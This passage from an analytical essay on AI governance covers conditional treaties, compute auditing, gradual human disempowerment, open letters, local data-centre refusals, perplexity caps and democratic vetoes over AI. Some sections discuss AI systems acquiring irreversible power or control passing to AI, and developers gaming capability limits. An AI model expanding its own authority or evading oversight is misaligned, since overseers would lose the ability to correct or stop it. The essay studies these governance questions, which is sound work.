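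A conditional commitment removes a different risk, that of holding back alone. If a treaty takes effect only once both countries have ratified it, a country that signs first doesn't have to hold back until the other joins. It gets 4 if the other also signs and 2 if not, while refusing gets it 2 either way. The pledge for delivery drivers worked on the same principle. But a country could sign and then cheat, so the treaty would still need inspectors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic wants something similar among companies, with the leading AI companies, including itself, ready to slow down together if AI starts to develop the next generation of models.

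The game leaves out many factors. A country with a long lead, for example, could hold back alone for a while without falling behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated may also prefer that both countries race rather than both hold back, and inspections wouldn't change that preference.

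### Whether inspectors could tell

Training the most capable models takes huge amounts of computing power, which inspectors can measure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by task and publish the totals. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing to make models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

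Dean and Larsen argue that companies could cheat the basic version of this scheme too easily, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If so, a company could not hide a return from 20% to 66%, though a small secret project might go unnoticed.

Inspectors also need to be able to publish what they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

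That is a legitimate reason, and it would be an even bigger obstacle between rival countries, since the details that prove a country has slowed down may also help its rival catch up. A treaty could let inspectors see everything but publish only whether each country had complied. Anthropic is planning something like this inspector access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators about the same access as the company's internal risk teams. The public would still have to trust the evaluators about much of what they saw.

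### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the power to refuse even if no country loses an AI race and no AI system rebels. Firms serve people fairly well partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a degree of consent. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and competitors will overtake those that don't.

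With each replacement, the institution loses less when people refuse. In the game between a person and an operator, this lowers L, the value of keeping the person. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and half the workforce strikes for a month, it loses about 3.3% of a year's revenue. If it gets only 20% from wages and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it about 0.8%. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their cooperation.

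Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, it may influence whether they object.

One objection is that voters keep their legal power however little they earn. Pensioners do very well in many democracies, although most no longer work. Norway has remained democratic even though oil revenue makes the state less dependent on taxpayers, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its schools, hospitals and army. In Fearon's model, elections depend on citizens being able to remove a ruler who ignores the result. Voting rights might outlast people's economic importance by decades and still be hard to enforce if a government with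 automated forces stopped respecting them.

AI may also strengthen oversight, since it can search thousands of rulings or help a small group check an official's figures. This is a good reason to doubt that people must lose power as AI improves. Whether they do will depend on who has the better models and whether officials have to release the records citizens want to check.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs much more evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues describe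 incentives but have not measured such a loss.

Their more modest claim, that withdrawing labour becomes less effective as machines replace it, is easier to accept. It is also a reason to give people a legal power to refuse while institutions still need their work.

### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it.

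No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The letter could not bind anyone. It called for universal participation and verification, which the game suggests are necessary, but nobody had set up inspections or a way for companies to commit only if others did. Most of those who signed weren't training such models, so a developer could learn nothing from their signatures about what its rivals would do. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company that July.

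The institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

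The proposed prohibition is closer to wholesale rejection than the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. It would have no end date, so developers would have to make the case for lifting it, whereas the pause would end unless its supporters won an extension. Lifting the prohibition would also require public support, so even a safe system would stay prohibited if people didn't want it.

But the statement isn't binding either. A law based on it would have to define both conditions, including which scientists count, how many may disagree, and whether an opinion poll is enough to show public support. The disputes over blank ballots in Maryland and Hawaii suggest that officials would argue about such details even if the law spelled them out. The law would also have to specify which countries' publics must agree, since a prohibition that one country's voters could lift would not protect people elsewhere.

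### Local votes on data centres

Communities have had more success refusing the data centres that run AI. Pi and colleagues mention activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. The following month Google withdrew its plan for a data centre in Indianapolis just before the council could vote on it.

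These decisions are binding only within the jurisdiction that makes them. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre, and the developer continued with a revised plan outside the city limits. A state's decision can apply to a larger area. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

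Suppose a company has ten possible sites, and each town independently has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is about 3%. Even if each town were 95% likely to refuse, the company would find a site about 40% of the time. Local refusals can therefore raise costs and cause delays, but they are unlikely to stop AI development unless nearly every suitable place refuses.

Local decisions about data centres are poor evidence of what people think about AI, because many residents object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity. Someone might use a chatbot every day and still vote against a data centre next door. A town might welcome a data centre for the tax revenue even though most of its residents would support a ban on superintelligence.

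A moratorium can still win better terms. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter rules on energy efficiency. The government used the pause to decide what it would accept, so it repaired the terms rather than rejecting data centres altogether.

### Agreed limits on capability

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably.

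In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers could measure a shared limit using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

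On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

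Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This later stage of training rewards a model for good results, and the loss figure doesn't cover it.

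The evidence supports Kaplan's point that loss misses some gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability rose 52% as fast among downloadable models with the same perplexity as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would give companies a strong reason to improve the other stages.

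Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development. They agree that developers could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably make it look much worse at predicting ordinary text than it was. But a numerical limit is harder to manipulate than a requirement that each developer write a convincing argument for its own model's safety.

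Developers could also reach any limit very quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the best current model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate. At the new rate it would take less than four months, too little time for most legislatures to hold hearings and vote.

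### Who would have the veto

OpenAI's proposal leaves the decision with developers. As Constantin points out, it doesn't set the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a published numerical limit would at least let outsiders see when a company had crossed it. But a developer could still change its mind, and citizens couldn't make it stop.

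OpenAI promises more in its stated principles. In 2023, it argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to arrange this. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be democratic and "not just made by AI labs". The November proposal again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without proposing how society would decide.

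Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit set close to the level of today's best models could protect the leading companies from competitors, whether or not they intended that. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so developers might need a government's permission even for a voluntary limit.

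Legislation could give the public more control. Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as summarised by Mowshowitz. Developers would have to assess risks and accept tests and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas, so that states could be stricter. If federal law instead overrode stricter state laws, Congress could cancel every state's refusal at once.

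Such a law would give the public a veto only if legislators set the limit, an independent body measured companies against it, and, before crossing the limit, a company needed approval from people whom voters can remove. The law should also require notice well in advance. At the rate that Cotra and colleagues found, a company giving six months' notice would have to report while it was still 0.078 above the limit.

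Even this would mainly let the public decide when each limit should move. "Evolving limits" are based on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable once the safeguards are ready. People who don't want superintelligence at all would need the right to keep a limit where it is, even after AI has passed every safety test. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, but under their proposal developers would judge whether building it would surrender that control.

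### Power that people cannot take back

Some decisions would make later refusal impossible. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against giving AI systems high-stakes, real-world power that could become effectively irrevocable. The company expects to let AI act more independently as trust grows, but it considers granting irrevocable power a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

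The constitution also addresses a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that check. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier or official might. This could be a valuable safeguard, but citizens would depend on a refusal that a company trained into its product and can change.

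OpenAI's leaders have taken a similar position. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman thinks control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agree that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards.

Neither company can prevent its customers from doing this gradually. A government might let AI manage its electricity grid, then its air defences, then the repair of both. Each contract might allow cancellation, but after several years, cancelling any of them might endanger citizens if the government had no fallback.

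Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest three boundaries for AI systems: they should never have the final say on decisions that are very hard to reverse, should not directly control critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and should not expand their own powers without outside approval. Shu and Wei argue that low error rates are not enough because the risk accumulates over many actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, and AI systems take a million independent actions, the chance of at least one such loss is about 63%.

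Shu and Wei also offer a proof that these boundaries keep humans in control, but it is weaker than it looks. Their third condition limits only how fast an AI system's authority may grow, so small yearly increases could eventually take it past any fixed level. Human approval may also become a formality when officials are under pressure to save time. A law could address the first problem by capping total authority and making every grant expire unless legislators renew it. It could also require a public vote on grants that would be especially hard to undo.

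### What refusal would cost

Refusing advanced AI could also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks that if developers stopped, people would lose these benefits or authoritarian governments would build the technology instead. He still wants to slow development, and expects progress to seem fast even then.

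Suppose AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and a one-year delay would postpone them all by a year. A million more people would die because of the delay. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1 in 8,000. If the treatments would save 30 million people a year, half the number who now die each year, the delay would have to reduce that chance by more than about 1 in 270.

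This comparison counts only people alive today, and it is useful only to those who can estimate how much a delay would reduce the danger. A year's delay might not reduce it at all if developers did no safety work or the least careful company caught up. The harms and benefits of a delay would also fall on different people. Someone with a terminal illness could lose their only chance of a cure, while everyone else would gain a small reduction in risk.

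A refusal can be narrower than a ban on AI. The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would not stop a hospital from using a model to read scans or a laboratory from using one to design drugs. Nobody knows how many of the hoped-for cures need superintelligence, and those who propose a prohibition should fund the medical research that can proceed without it.

### Countries that never had a say

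The game had only two players, and most countries are neither. A country with no advanced AI company can forbid its own public bodies to use AI, but it can't stop another country from building a system that takes customers from its exporters or causes a worldwide disaster.

A country may also have limited choices about its own public services. Tran notes that a model in a domestic data centre can still depend on foreign chips, software and updates, and that export controls or supply problems can remove options with little warning. Building a national AI industry would reduce this dependence, but might strengthen local companies and officials without giving workers or communities more say.

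A few governments can withhold something that AI developers want. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and the European Union can close a large market. Malawi has no comparable influence, although its people would also be at risk from an AI disaster. Because they have so few doctors, they might gain more than most from AI that could do some of a doctor's work.

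An agreement between the United States and China could slow the race, but it would leave the roughly 79% of people who live elsewhere with no vote on whether to slow down, when to resume or who gets the resulting medicines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial model. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises. An AI treaty could make the promised benefits easier to enforce by requiring the leading countries to share medical advances before raising a capability limit, and by giving other countries a vote on raising it.
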